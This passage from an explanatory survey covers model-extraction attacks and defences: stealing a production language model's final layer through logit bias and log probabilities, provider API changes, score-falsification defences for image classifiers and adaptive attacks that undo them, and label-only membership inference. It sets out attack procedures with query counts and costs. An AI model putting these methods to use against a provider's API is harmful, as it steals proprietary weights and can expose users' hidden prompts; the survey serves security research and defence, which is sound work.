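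The attack also works on more restricted interfaces. Suppose the API returns only the top log probability and permits no bias except −1. Lowering the logit of "bird" by 1 raises the probability of "fish" from 64.4% to 65.7%, and the attacker can calculate from this increase that "bird" had a probability of 3.2%.

If the API returns no log probabilities, the attacker sets the temperature to zero so the model always picks the token with the highest logit. They then search for the bias at which "bird" replaces "fish", which is 3. The same kind of search finds a classifier's decision boundary from hard labels. It works here because logit bias, unlike a prompt, can be finely adjusted. Searching for many tokens at once reduces the number of queries needed.

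Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries each method needed per logit and how precisely it recovered the logits:

| What the API returns | Bias allowed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities | −100 to 100 | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log probability | 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Token only, searching one token at a time | −100 to 100 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Token only, searching many tokens at once | −100 to 100 | 3.7 | 18.0 |

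Removing log probabilities therefore means the attack needs more queries but doesn't stop it, much as with classifiers. All of these methods need logit bias, although Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as a freely adjustable temperature, might also leak logits. The data budget hardly matters because random prompts are good enough.

### What the attack took

The researchers tested five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

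| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. In an accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the researchers wrote that they had previously dismissed model extraction as impractical.

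The attack cost little money but needed many queries. The estimated number was under 20 million for ada's last layer and under 400 million for a GPT-3.5 model's. A strict rate limit could therefore stop an attacker who could easily afford the attack.

In LLaMA 7B, the stolen layer W has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the model's total. The layer can't generate text without the layers that produce the hidden states, so the attacker gains none of the model's abilities. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next one. Training a student model on the target's text could transfer abilities, and requires neither log probabilities nor logit bias.

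### How the providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top log probabilities. A user on the company's developer forum dated the change to 3 March 2024 and observed that bias still influenced which token the model chose (*Logit_bias does not work now*). A poster in another thread reported that the API now returned up to 20 log probabilities instead of five (*Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*).

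After the change, biasing "bird" no longer brings it into the list of top log probabilities, so the cheapest attack fails. Searches that use only the token the model outputs still work. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack costs ten times as much when an attacker can't combine logit bias with log probabilities.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also discusses stronger defences. Removing logit bias would stop the paper's attacks, but developers use it to control what a model writes. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses and still block the attack. A provider could also disguise the hidden dimension by adding random numbers to the hidden state and small extra columns to the output weight matrix W. This made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions. Compressing the weights, which many providers already do to save memory, didn't help. The attack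 found the dimension of LLaMA 7B just as easily with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

### A fingerprint for customers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 answers from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and faulty answers would push the estimate up. From this they inferred that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters at a time, like other models of that width.

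Both steps are uncertain. Many models have widths that aren't powers of two, including babbage-002 (1,536) and two LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). The parameter count also depends on the number of layers, which the attack doesn't reveal. The forum post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* uses a rough formula, 10 × layers × width², which gives 5.4 billion for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

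Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could learn. The set of outputs a model can give, which they call its image, differs between models and even between successive training checkpoints of one model. A customer who has recorded the image can check for unannounced changes. If the logits change but the image doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the image changes too, the last layer has changed. The same test could expose a company that resells an open model in breach of its licence, unless the company retrains the model slightly first.

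They concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm and that providers did not need to change their APIs. They also doubted that OpenAI's fix would last. Once an attacker has obtained a model's image, reconstructing a full list of logits takes only about d measurements, instead of one for each token in the vocabulary. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with five log probabilities per answer, they estimated 800 queries instead of at least 20,000. The attacker could also publish the image for others to use.

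### Attempts to go further

An attacker could next narrow down G. Nearly all language models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the hidden states lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. An attacker who worked out the ellipsoid's exact shape would know W up to a rotation, which has about half as many unknown numbers as G.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that this takes roughly d²/2 answers instead of d, or about 8.4 million for a hidden dimension of 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The time needed for the calculation that follows grows with the sixth power of d and, by a rough extrapolation,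 would be thousands of years for a model of that size. The researchers carried it out on a model with one million parameters.

They propose using this difficulty as a safeguard. Since nobody can practically work out a large model's ellipsoid from its answers, a trusted third party who knows the ellipsoid could verify that a disputed output came from that model.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theft of entire models, but its analysis is theoretical and covers a mathematically simpler class that includes hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model.

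Log probabilities can also expose what someone else typed. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the relation z = W·h to help reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's outputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the top 20 logits were enough for better-than-chance predictions of details in the input that the user hadn't asked about. Providers therefore have a reason to withhold log probabilities even if they don't mind revealing a layer.

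### Access in 2025 and 2026

Libon and colleagues write that log probabilities were once widely available, but that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. Finlayson and colleagues write that by late 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a handful of models. Its API still let users find the log probability of any token using logit bias.

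The restrictions are tightest for reasoning models. Microsoft's August 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on Azure lists log probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for these models. An attacker who has neither option can't use any of the methods above.

OpenAI's own API is less uniform. According to an error message that a developer quoted in March 2026 in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support log probabilities. The developer expected the same error from GPT-5 models generally. But in January another developer had reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both versions returned log probabilities with reasoning switched off, though not when the developer asked for answers in a fixed format. In July 2026, OpenAI's help pages still described logit bias, with the same range of −100 to 100.

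The evidence about Google is more limited. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a developer reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for log probabilities. The developer sent the request through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so the report doesn't show whether Google's own interface would have rejected it.

These restrictions also affect customers who are not trying to copy a model. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini had to remove log probabilities from their requests and asked for another way to score the model's confidence.

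## Falsifying the confidence scores of image classifiers

Instead of withholding confidence scores, a provider can falsify them slightly. The changes should do little harm to a customer who reads a single answer but a lot of harm to a student model trained on thousands. Researchers have proposed many such defences for image classifiers since 2018. How well they work depends mostly on whether the provider is willing to change the top class and whether the attacker trains on the scores as received.

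### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, replaced each score y with:

ŷ = α · [y − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(y)) − ½)]

Here s is the sigmoid function, which turns a logistic regression's sum into a probability, and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The parameter β sets the strength of the distortion, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula lowers high scores and raises low ones, and the provider picks settings that leave the top class with the highest score.

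Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the scores 0.929 for cat, 0.070 for fox and 0.001 for dog. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, the customer receives 0.785, 0.108 and 0.108. The falsified scores hide that this cat looks more like a fox than a dog, and they understate the target's confidence.

Near 0 and 1, two different true scores can produce the same output, as happened here with 0.070 and 0.001, so an attacker who knows the formula can't just run it backwards. For a classifier with K classes, each answer could come from up to 2^K different sets of true scores.

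Lee and colleagues aimed only to make the scores so misleading that an attacker would do better to ignore them and train on the labels, which takes longer. To see how much longer, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits. A student trained on true scores reached 97% agreement with the target using 300 images, while a student trained on labels reached only 96% using 19,200, 64 times as many. When an attacker trained on the falsified scores, the defence lowered the student's agreement with the target by more than 20% on every dataset they tested.

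### Turning the student's gradient

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced prediction poisoning in 2020. It works on the training step itself. Suppose the student currently gives class i the probability fᵢ(x), and let gᵢ be the gradient of log fᵢ(x), the direction in which to change the student's parameters to make it more confident in class i. When the student trains on the scores y, its parameters move in the direction:

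u = y₁g₁ + y₂g₂ + … + yₙgₙ

The scores are the weights in this sum, so whoever sets the scores can steer the student. Prediction poisoning looks for scores ỹ whose direction ũ points as far away from u as possible:

maximise 1 − (ũ · u) / (|ũ| |u|), where ũ = ỹ₁g₁ + … + ỹₙgₙ

subject to ỹᵢ ≥ 0, Σ ỹᵢ = 1 and Σ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The limit ε caps the distortion, measured as the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the scores. The distortion can be at most 2, which would mean moving from complete certainty about one class to complete certainty about another. The provider can't see the attacker's student network, so it calculates the gradients on a stand-in and hopes that the two behave similarly.

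This is slow, because the provider needs a separate gradient for every class. In one measurement on a ten-class classifier, answering 1,000 queries took 30.76 seconds with prediction poisoning and 1.28 seconds without. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) proposed a faster method called gradient redirection. The provider chooses a direction z in which to push the student and maximises ũ · z under the same limits. Because ũ · z is a weighted sum of the values gᵢ · z, one per class, it is easy to maximise. The provider adds ε/2 to the score of the class with the highest value (or less, if that score reaches 1) and takes the same amount from the classes with the lowest values. A shortcut computes all the values at once, using roughly as much computation as three more passes through the stand-in network, however many classes there are. The provider can also choose z to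 plant a behaviour in the student, such as a hidden watermark.

Returning to the photograph, suppose that "dog" has the highest value and "cat" the lowest:

| Class | True scores | Reverse sigmoid | Gradient redirection, ε = 0.8 | Gradient redirection, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.929 | 0.785 | 0.529 | 0.429 |
| Fox | 0.070 | 0.108 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.001 | 0.108 | 0.401 | 0.501 |

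In the last column, the top class has changed. An attacker would now be told that the photograph shows a dog, but so would an honest customer.

### An attacker who ignores the scores

In the other two falsified columns, "cat" still has the highest score, so an attacker can keep the top class and discard the rest. Like rounding, a defence that preserves the top class can't protect a model better than removing the scores would. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this and treated label-only training as the least any attacker could achieve against such a defence.

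Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, tested how much the choice matters. They trained four target classifiers, and their attacker queried each with 50,000 photographs from a different public collection. The student had the same architecture as the target. Every defence in the table below had to leave the top class unchanged and keep distortion to at most 1, apart from small overshoots. ModelGuard-W, one of the two defences that Tang and colleagues designed, pushes the scores as far from the truth as these limits allow, on the assumption that the attacker will train on them more or less as received. The figures are the student's accuracy in per cent.

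| Target (number of classes) | True scores | Labels only | Reverse sigmoid | Prediction poisoning | ModelGuard-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 87.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 66.0 | 55.5 | 62.8 | 59.4 | 53.1 |
| CUB200, birds (200) | 71.3 | 49.1 | 57.7 | 49.9 | 32.1 |
| Caltech256 (256) | 83.0 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 66.2 | 56.0 |

The "labels only" figures apply to all three defences, because the attacker gets the same labels from each. ModelGuard-W looks by far the strongest if the attacker trains on its scores, but an attacker who discards them and trains on labels alone raises the student's accuracy on Caltech256 from 56.0% to 72.5%. Reverse sigmoid fails because, at this level of distortion, a student trained on its scores was still more accurate than one trained on labels, so the attacker had no reason to discard them.

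An attacker loses more accuracy by discarding the scores when the classes are numerous and similar. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the scores contain a lot of information about which species resemble each other, and the student was 22 percentage points less accurate without them. The difference was less than four points for CIFAR-10, which has ten very different classes. Tang and colleagues concluded that no defence can protect the CIFAR-10 classifier effectively without changing its top class.

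The attacker's data matters too. In another set of tests, the attacker had only 1,000 real photographs and altered them to make further queries. Against prediction poisoning on Caltech256, the student model reached 8.5% when trained on the scores as received and 29.9% when trained on labels only. A researcher who tested only the attack using scores would have reported a near-perfect defence.

### What it costs to change the top class

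A provider can also poison the labels by letting the top class change. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) calls such defences accuracy-constrained because the provider decides how much accuracy to sacrifice and distorts the scores up to that limit.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how much prediction poisoning raises the error rate of a copied model. Their attacker copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using images from ImageNet. When the provider accepted one percentage point of additional error in its own service, the copy's error rate was 12.6% with poisoning and 9.8% with random noise. At five points, the rates were 22.6% and 10.6%. Gradient redirection did more damage than the earlier methods at most of the levels they tested. But when they limited the distortion of the scores to 0.1, prediction poisoning was no better than random noise. The copy's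 error rate was 8.7% with poisoning and 9.0% with noise.

A five-point drop in accuracy is a lot for honest customers, who would get wrong answers to one question in twenty that the model could have answered correctly. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that a defence that poisons every answer must therefore change each one only slightly. To avoid this limit, some designs poison only the answers to unusual-looking queries, which helps only if the attacker's queries look unusual.

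### Undoing the falsification

Discarding the scores is the simplest adaptive attack, but an attacker may also be able to recover the true scores. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, presented a two-stage attack in which one network identifies the provider's defence and another turns falsified scores back into true ones. To train these networks, the attacker applies known defences to the outputs of their own small models, which produces pairs of true and falsified scores. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two stages and reports that it raised student accuracy by up to 82.42% against four defences. It also reports promising results on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++, whose defences were unknown to the attacker.

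Tang and colleagues tested D-DAE themselves. Against prediction poisoning on Caltech256, it raised the student's accuracy from 66.2% to 80.2%, only three points below a student trained on true scores. Against ModelGuard-W, a student trained on the repaired scores was less accurate (51.0%) than one trained on the falsified scores.

Tang and colleagues also designed a stronger attack, partial Bayes. The attacker builds a table of possible true scores and the falsified scores each would produce, then averages all the true scores that match the API's answer. This recovered almost everything that reverse sigmoid and prediction poisoning had hidden. However, to keep the table manageable, they filled it with candidates close to the true scores, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The result is therefore a worst case for the provider, and a real attacker may well recover less. D-DAE doesn't need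 this knowledge, and its results alone show that prediction poisoning can be largely undone.

In a third approach, smoothing, the attacker sends several slightly altered copies of each image and averages the answers. Q is then several times D, though both papers that tested the attack describe the budget only as 50,000 images or queries. Smoothing works even when the API returns only labels. If some copies of a photograph are labelled "cat" and others "fox", the average is a rough confidence score. On CIFAR-100, smoothing raised the accuracy of a student trained on labels from 55.5% to 61.2%.

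### ModelGuard's reply

The second defence by Tang and colleagues, ModelGuard-S, is meant to keep attackers from recovering the true scores. For each class, the provider keeps a list of score vectors. For each query, the provider returns the first vector on the list that lies within the distortion limit of the true scores. If there is none, the provider returns the true scores and adds them to the end of the list. Many different true score vectors thus produce the same reply, and an attacker can't tell which of them produced it.

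If the provider always returned the closest vector instead of following the list's order, the reply to a given image could change as the list grew. An attacker who saw the change could infer that the true scores lay near the border between two entries. Tang and colleagues tried this version on Caltech256. When the attacker sent the same 50,000 images a second time, 2,335 replies were different, and averaging the two replies cut the attacker's error in estimating those true scores by about a third. With the ordered list, a repeated query always gets the same reply, so an attacker can't benefit in this way from having a larger Q than D.

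Tang and colleagues support the design with a lower bound on the attacker's error. If Y stands for the true scores of N queries over C classes, and Ỹ for the attacker's best reconstruction, then:

E[|Ỹ − Y|²] ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h / NC)

Here h is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain Y remains once the attacker has seen the replies. It grows with the number of true answers that share a reply, and the error cannot fall below the bound however much computing the attacker does. But the bound applies only to error in the scores, and a student model can still learn from the labels.

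The next table gives the highest student accuracy that any of the tested attacks achieved against each defence, again in per cent.

| Target | Reverse sigmoid | Prediction poisoning | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | API returns labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| CUB200 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 67.7 | 55.6 | 53.3 |
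| Caltech256 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 75.8 |

ModelGuard-W, the strongest defence against passive attackers, drops well behind ModelGuard-S on three of the four targets. ModelGuard-S protects a model about as well as returning only labels, with differences of around two points in either direction. Its advantage is that customers still get usable scores. One common use is to flag images unlike anything the model was trained on, for which the top score tends to be low. Tang and colleagues measured how well this works on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Labels alone give 0.5, while ModelGuard-S stayed at 0.8 or above for distortion limits up to 0.75, and mostly above 0.7 for limits up to 1.5.

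### QUEEN's reply

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, allow the top class to change, but try to reserve the worst answers for customers who have already learned a lot. The provider maps each query to a point on a plane, where the images of a class form a cluster. Queries near the middle of a cluster are the most useful for training a student. The provider answers these honestly at first and tracks how much of the cluster the customer has covered. Once coverage passes a set threshold, the provider gives new queries in that region answers designed to reverse the student's training. For queries outside the region, it shifts the scores towards another class without changing the top class.

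In ordinary training, the push on the student's logits is proportional to y − p, the target's scores minus the student's own. If the provider returns 2p − y instead of y, the push becomes (2p − y) − p = p − y, which is the opposite. For the cat photograph, if the student's current scores are p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the provider returns (0.071, 0.530, 0.399), and the student becomes less confident in "cat". In practice, the provider has to estimate p from its own models. Because 2p − y often contains negative numbers, the provider returns valid scores that point in as similar a direction as possible.

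*QUEEN* reports tests with essentially the same attacks as *ModelGuard*, including the 50,000-query budget. The results for CIFAR-10 vary enormously with what the attacker does with the answers:

| Attacker's method | Student accuracy without defence | Student accuracy with QUEEN |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the scores as received | 87.42% | 10.00% |
| Train on labels only | 83.78% | 81.17% |
| Recover the scores with D-DAE | 87.42% | 78.21% |
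| Recover the scores with partial Bayes | 87.42% | 84.24% |

QUEEN completely defeated a passive attacker, whose student model reached 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. An attacker who trained on the labels lost less than three points. The defence also lowered the target's accuracy from 92.74% to 90.01%, so honest customers lost about as much accuracy as this attacker. In the same tests, an API that returned only labels held the best attacker to 85.24%, one point above QUEEN's best result, without lowering the target's accuracy.

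*QUEEN* claims that its defence outperforms earlier ones in most cases, but compares it only with ModelGuard-W, on the grounds that this is usually the better version of ModelGuard. Tang and colleagues recommend ModelGuard-S because ModelGuard-W is vulnerable to recovery attacks. Figures from the two papers also cannot safely be compared. For the bird classifier, a student trained on labels reached 49.1% in the *ModelGuard* tests and 73.1% in the *QUEEN* tests, although both papers describe the same architecture, source of query images and number of queries.

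QUEEN also has to recognise the same customer across queries. An attacker with several accounts could stay below the threshold on each, and *QUEEN* leaves that problem to systems that detect linked internet addresses.

### Label-only membership inference

Researchers made a similar discovery about membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so early attacks used the confidence scores. Defences such as MemGuard (2019) added noise to the scores without changing the top class.

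In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues inferred whether a record was in a model's training data without using confidence scores. They submitted altered versions of the record and checked whether the predicted label changed. A model usually keeps the same label under larger alterations if it was trained on the record. These attacks performed about as well as those that used scores, and defences that only masked the scores didn't stop them. Changing how the model is trained did help, such as by using differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model.

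## How much suitable data the attacker already has

Attacks that calculate a model's weights can use made-up inputs, but an attacker who trains a student model on the target's answers needs suitable inputs. For a classifier of bird species, the ideal inputs are photographs of those species, taken in much the same way as the provider's training images. Researchers call such inputs in-distribution, and they call inputs of a different kind, such as photographs of kitchens, out-of-distribution. The difference is one of degree, so photographs of other birds fall somewhere in between.

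Researchers disagree about which inputs a realistic attacker has. *D-ADD* assumes that attackers have little or no access to the target's training data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses 60% of each dataset to train the target and gives the attacker another 20%, so the attacker's inputs are in-distribution. This choice affects whether extraction is worthwhile, because an attacker with plenty of in-distribution data could label it some other way and train a good model without the target.

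### Three attackers

The best-supplied attacker has images like the target's training data, sends them to the API and trains a student on the answers.

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) studied an attacker who doesn't know the target's training data, architecture or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the target photographs from an unrelated collection and trains the student to reproduce the target's scores. A bird classifier has to divide its scores among bird species even for a photograph of a kitchen, and the way it divides them reflects the shapes and colours it associates with each species. Orekondy and his colleagues also used reinforcement learning to choose more informative photographs, which reduced the number of queries in some settings. They estimated that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API could cost as little as $30.

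An attacker with no images can use either of two attacks from 2021, one by Truong, Maini and colleagues and the other, MAZE, by Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi. In both, the attacker trains a second network, a generator, to produce images on which the student and the target disagree. The attacker then trains the student on the target's answers to these images, and repeats both steps. To improve the generator, the attacker must know how slight changes to an image affect the target's scores. They can only estimate this by querying altered versions of the image, which takes a great many queries.

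The table below compares the three approaches on CIFAR-10. The first two rows come from Shafran and colleagues. The ImageNet rows come from *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-tested Knockoff Nets. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) collects the figures for the ImageNet and generator attacks.

| Attacker's images | Queries | API returns | Target accuracy | Student accuracy |
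|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the target's training set | 5,000 | Scores | 95.5% | 79.2% |
| Half of the target's training set | 25,000 | Scores | 95.5% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | Scores | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | Labels | 94.6% | 53.6% |
| Generated (Truong et al.) | 20 million | Scores | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Generated (MAZE) | 30 million | Scores | 92.3% | 89.9% |

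Attackers needed 100,000 ImageNet photographs or 20 million generated images to reach about 88%. The attacker with real training images passed that level between 5,000 and 25,000 queries, so one suitable image was as useful as 4 to 20 ImageNet photographs, or 800 to 4,000 generated images. The second ratio is more reliable because Shafran and colleagues attacked the same target model as Truong and colleagues. The attackers in the ImageNet rows also had the advantage of pre-trained students.

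When the target withheld its scores, the student trained by the attacker with ImageNet photographs fell from 88.2% to 53.6%. If the target labels a kitchen "sparrow", most of the useful information is in the other scores. An attacker with in-distribution images loses much less, because the label alone is usually correct and useful. The drop for ImageNet photographs may overstate the strength of the defence, because later attackers found better ways to use labels on unrelated images. One such attack reached 83.1% with only 30,000 queries in the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues.

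### What the target adds

Shafran and colleagues tried to separate the benefit to the attacker of getting the target's answers from the benefit of having the images. They gave the attacker a random share of the target's training set and compared students trained on it with the target's scores, the target's predicted labels, and the correct labels from the dataset.

The target's labels were no better than the correct ones. Its scores improved accuracy by about four percentage points when the attacker had few images, but this advantage disappeared as the number grew. Students trained on the target's answers didn't learn noticeably faster either, except when images were scarce. Shafran and colleagues concluded that the target acted as a "labeling oracle", which saved the attacker from labelling the images but added little else.

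They found the same pattern in language. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the target scored 83.6%. Students reached 77.9% with a tenth of the target's training data and 81.9% with half.

The researchers then let the attacker also send other inputs, up to a total equal to the size of the original training set. An attacker who already had half the training data gained at most 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNLI. Attackers with less data gained more, but on CIFAR-10 only two kinds of extra input allowed a successful extraction: photographs from CIFAR-100, which has some similar classes, and generated images, for which the researchers had to raise the limit to 20 million queries.

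Shafran and colleagues re-ran Knockoff Nets on classifiers of birds, indoor scenes and everyday objects, and also found that the share of in-distribution data mattered more than the method of choosing queries. They therefore want researchers to compare any new attack with a student model trained only on the data the attacker already had. Without that comparison, an attack can look efficient because of its data even when its method contributes little.

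They conclude more broadly that people often exaggerate the practical threat. An attacker without suitable data needs a huge number of queries, and one with suitable data could get it labelled elsewhere. This argument assumes the attacker wants capability. An attacker who wants fidelity needs to reproduce the target's mistakes, which human labellers can't supply.

### Paying for queries or for human answers

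Whether the argument holds depends on the price of an answer. In the cost formula that Shafran and colleagues use, the attacker pays to collect n inputs, then pays either q for each answer from the target or l for each answer from a human. Extraction therefore saves n × (l − q). The collection cost affects the saving as a share of the total cost, but not its amount. The next table uses invented prices for 10,000 inputs and assumes that answers from both sources produce equally good students.

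| Task | Collecting one input | One query | One human answer | Extraction | Own labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling everyday photographs | $0.01 | $0.001 | $0.04 | $110 | $500 |
| Diagnosing medical scans | $20 | $0.10 | $10 | $201,000 | $300,000 |
| Writing solutions to hard problems | $0.10 | $0.05 | $30 | $1,500 | $301,000 |

For everyday photographs, extraction saves $390, which may not be worth the risk of getting caught. For medical scans it saves $99,000, but the attacker still has to spend $200,000 collecting them. Shafran and colleagues say that medical data differs from their main example because it is so expensive to collect.

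The third row is the best argument against their conclusion. Problems are cheap to collect, but detailed solutions are expensive, so extraction cuts the cost by more than 99%. A strong language model may also give better answers than anyone the attacker could hire, and can supply reasoning or a consistent style of behaviour that a class label doesn't contain. An attacker with unlimited prompts could therefore still have good reason to pay for the answers, as in the imitation of commercial language models. The experiments by Shafran and colleagues don't rule this out, because they only covered classification tasks that already had correct labels.

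If unrelated images such as ImageNet photographs are free, 100,000 queries at $0.001 each cost $100, slightly less than extraction with suitable photographs. At $0.01 each, the queries cost $1,000, twice as much as paying people to label 10,000 suitable photographs.

### Resources that matter more or less than expected

Oliynyk and colleagues agree that the attacker's data is crucial, but they consider the threat greater than earlier work suggested. They trained 180 student models against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, varying the images, the number of queries, the student's architecture and how they chose queries. The API returned only labels.

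The table below shows the student's accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the target. The student was ResNet-18, a common image network, which the researchers had pre-trained on ImageNet. CINIC-10 is an image dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The generated images came from a public diffusion model, which can produce pictures of a requested subject.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 training images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
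|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

With CINIC-10, the attacker needed about 5,000 queries to train a student as good as one trained with 1,000 queries on the original images, and about 45,000 to match 5,000. The number of extra queries needed with less suitable data therefore grew as the attacker aimed for a better student. With generated images, even 45,000 queries weren't enough to match 1,000 on the original images.

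Oliynyk and colleagues think researchers have overstated the importance of knowing the target's architecture. When the target was a small network called SimpleNet, which scored 91.8%, a student with the same architecture reached 90.3%, while a larger, pre-trained student that suited the data better reached 96.3%.

They also argue that an attacker without real data doesn't need millions of queries. With 10,000 generated images, active learning, which picks the images likely to improve the student most, raised accuracy from 73.7% to 78.5%. An earlier attack using generated images and labels needed 20 million queries to reach 78.7%. Two others reached 84.5% and 87.9% with 8 million, so a large query budget can still produce a more accurate student.

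However, "data-free" means something different here than it does for Truong and colleagues. The attacker has no photographs, but knows the classes and has a public image generator that has already learned what cats and trucks look like. Such generators make it less safe for a provider to assume that D is small. They work best for subjects common in public images, and would probably help less with an unusual kind of medical scan.

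Active learning with 1,000 or 5,000 generated images sometimes made the student worse, probably because it had been trained on too few images to identify which others would be useful. Even at 10,000 queries, active learning gained almost five points, which was small compared with the 18-point gap between generated and original images. Shafran and colleagues also found that data matters more than the method of choosing queries.

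Pre-training is one of the resources that earlier work understated. With 1,000 original images, a SimpleNet student trained from scratch reached 50.4%, compared with 82.3% for the pre-trained ResNet-18, although the difference in architecture may explain part of the gap. An attacker who starts from a good public model therefore needs less data and fewer queries, and some of the student's accuracy comes from the public model rather than the target.

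More accurate targets are also easier to copy faithfully, because students copy correct predictions more reliably than wrong ones. Even with 45,000 of the original images, students copied 98.4% of the correct predictions of the target in the table above but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. An attacker who wants the target's particular errors for reconnaissance therefore gets few of them this way.

The attacker may also misjudge the student's accuracy. A student trained on 45,000 generated images scored 95.1% on the attacker's held-out generated images but 77.1% on real CIFAR-10 images. With CINIC-10, the attacker's test underestimated the student, which scored 71.0% on that test and 89.4% on CIFAR-10.

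The two papers disagree more about what the experiments imply than about the experiments themselves. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that suitable images are easy to get, so extraction is easier than people thought. Shafran and colleagues reply, in effect, that an attacker who has those images has little need to extract a model. Both can be right about everyday photographs. Shafran and colleagues' argument is weakest where inputs are easy to get but good answers are hard to get.

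### Defences that mislead unusual queries

Adaptive Misinformation, a defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, returns misleading predictions for inputs that look out-of-distribution and the model's real predictions for the rest. This leaves most ordinary customers unaffected and can ruin an attack that relies on unrelated or generated images. But an attacker who sends in-distribution images gets real predictions, as a customer would. A favourable verdict on the defence therefore depends on the attacker not having such images.

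Shafran and colleagues built a similar mechanism to test how much attackers rely on out-of-distribution answers. They explain the idea with a classifier whose decision boundary is a straight line through the origin. Only the middle stretch of the line matters for the task, but an attacker can learn its slope from a query anywhere along it, because the same line continues outside that stretch. If the provider adds a different false line on each side, the attacker has five numbers to learn instead of one and can't tell which belong to the real task.

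In one experiment, the model gave its real answer if its highest score exceeded a threshold. Otherwise, a second component returned plausible but false scores. Attackers with little in-distribution data lost much or all of what they had gained from extra queries. The defence worked less well for language because nonsense sentences share many words with real ones, so the model was often confident about them.

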